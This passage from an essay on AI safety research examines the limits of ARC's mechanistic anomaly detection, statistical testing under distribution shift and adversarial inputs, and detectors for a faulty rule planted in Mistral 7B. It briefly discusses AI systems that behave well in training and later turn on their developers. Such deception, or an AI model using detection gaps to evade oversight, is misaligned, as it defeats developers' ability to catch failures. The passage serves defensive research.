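All of this assumes that someone can define and find such explanations. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that nobody has yet turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly postponed work on it to concentrate on the earlier step of understanding why models perform well in training. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's returning executive director estimates a chance of about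 10% that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

### Average-case evidence

A defender of the original argument can reply that it was meant to show what is probable, not to prove anything. A mechanism that has worked a million times will probably work again, and most users of an image classifier are not attackers. This reply is reasonable as long as new inputs come from the same source as the tested ones. If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, its error rate on further inputs of that kind is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 3 in a million after a million tests.

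This calculation needs no knowledge of mechanisms, but such knowledge lets us count the relevant tests. If a new input uses a mechanism that was active in only 300 of the million tests, the same rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the error rate for that mechanism.

Xu argues that under these conditions developers can flag every mechanism they have not seen before. The share of false alarms should be roughly one over the number of tests, and collecting more data reduces it further. But this share depends on how finely developers distinguish mechanisms. ARC imagines a behaviour with a billion equally important causes. If each input depended on one of them, a million tests would leave at least 99.9% of the causes unseen, and nearly every new input would raise an alarm. Grouping the causes more broadly would avoid these alarms, but each group could then contain untested failures.

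The statistical defence also weakens when the inputs change. Suppose errors have probability p under the test conditions, and no input becomes more than k times as likely under the new conditions. The new error probability is then at most kp. If p is 3 in a million and k is 100, this is still at most 3 in 10,000. But if the new conditions include inputs that could never have occurred in testing, no finite k exists, and we can't use the tests to limit the error probability. An attacker can deliberately choose such inputs, so a model can have a small error rate on random noise and still get every adversarial image wrong.

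Optimisation can have the same effect without a malicious attacker. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, one picks a smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Prime numbers always pass, and nearly all random numbers that pass are prime. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

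Someone who tests random numbers can safely ignore these exceptions. But if a computer searches for a number that passes for every a and also has some other useful property, and that property is rare among primes but common among composite numbers, the search may return mostly Carmichael numbers. In the extreme case, the search is limited to numbers above 3 that are divisible by 3. None of these are prime, so every number that passes is a Carmichael number, the smallest being 561. The test still performs the same calculation, but the search has selected inputs for which passing doesn't indicate that a number is prime.

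Better tests can tell primes from Carmichael numbers, and ARC's author knew of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient method can tell them apart. But the author gave only about a 20% chance that a general theorem excluding such cases is true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors.

ARC's current approach is never to assume that a model or its components will behave on unseen inputs as they did on seen ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this rule with the question of whether numbers below 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 40 more of the even kind. Ordinary sampling would give an estimated excess of 4% across all the numbers. ARC would instead presume that the unchecked numbers are evenly split, which gives an estimated excess of only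 40/2³⁰, or about 0.000004%.

The presumption can be wrong, and anyone who finds a hidden pattern would have to add it to the estimate. The rule applies to models but not to nature, because training has optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and nothing has optimised the world that way. Developers may therefore use samples to learn how often users ask for homework help, but not how the model will respond to requests it has never received.

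For some networks with random weights, ARC can already estimate the average output more efficiently than by sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on related work, describes methods that use a model's internals to estimate the chance of outputs too rare to appear in a sample, and these methods also outperform simple sampling. Such an estimate can reveal a danger that ordinary tests miss. But it is still an average over a stated range of inputs, and an attacker who can search for a failure can find one that occurs on only one input in a billion.

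### From image classifiers to language models

The argument has the same gap for language models, which can also apply a mechanism to a prompt on which it gives a bad answer. Average agreement can hide such cases, as it did for the published circuit in GPT-2 small, whose worst mismatch was nearly three times its average mismatch.

The causes found in image classifiers may not carry over as directly to language models. Johnston and colleagues compare adversarial images to cues that language models may use without their supervisors' knowledge, such as how people respond to flattery. In both cases, a model uses a regularity that people have overlooked. The analogy is plausible, but their experiments did not test whether language models contain non-robust features like those in image classifiers.

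A perturbation budget is also harder to define for text. Changing every pixel by one brightness level almost never changes what a photograph shows, but adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer to a question. Researchers can perturb a language model's embeddings by small amounts, as Elimadi did, but most of the resulting embeddings do not correspond to any text a user could type. A certificate for those perturbations would cover many inputs that can't occur and might leave out a dangerous rewording.

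Attackers can find strange prompts by automatic search. In the discussion of Erik Jenner's research proposals, a reader suggested building a test from adversarial text that makes a model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. One prompt would contain a sum whose answer is 170, and the other would contain a different sum followed by the adversarial text. The outputs would match, but only the first would depend on the sum. Another participant agreed that the second output seemed to have a different cause, but noted that this would be harder to say if the adversarial text happened to produce the right answer.

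Jenner also suggested adversarial examples as a possible stand-in for an AI system that behaves well in training and turns on its developers later. Backdoors are a common stand-in, but someone has to train the bad behaviour into the model. Nobody trains a classifier to fail on adversarial examples, so they are a closer match in that respect, although an image classifier does not plan its errors as such a system would.

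Experiments on language models have so far mostly used planted differences in behaviour, and even these can be hard to detect. When EleutherAI planted a faulty rule in Mistral 7B, a detector based on activations could tell almost perfectly, on most tasks, whether the model was using the rule or answering correctly. None of the methods tested could do this reliably for science questions or for judging a text's sentiment. Results on one task were therefore a poor guide to results on another, even with the same model and the same kind of planted rule.

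Researchers also can prove guarantees like those above only for models far smaller than current ones. *Returning to ARC* gives the example of randomly generated mathematics problems. Anyone can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves them, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. Without such an analysis, developers can't tell which changes in the problems would make the model fail.
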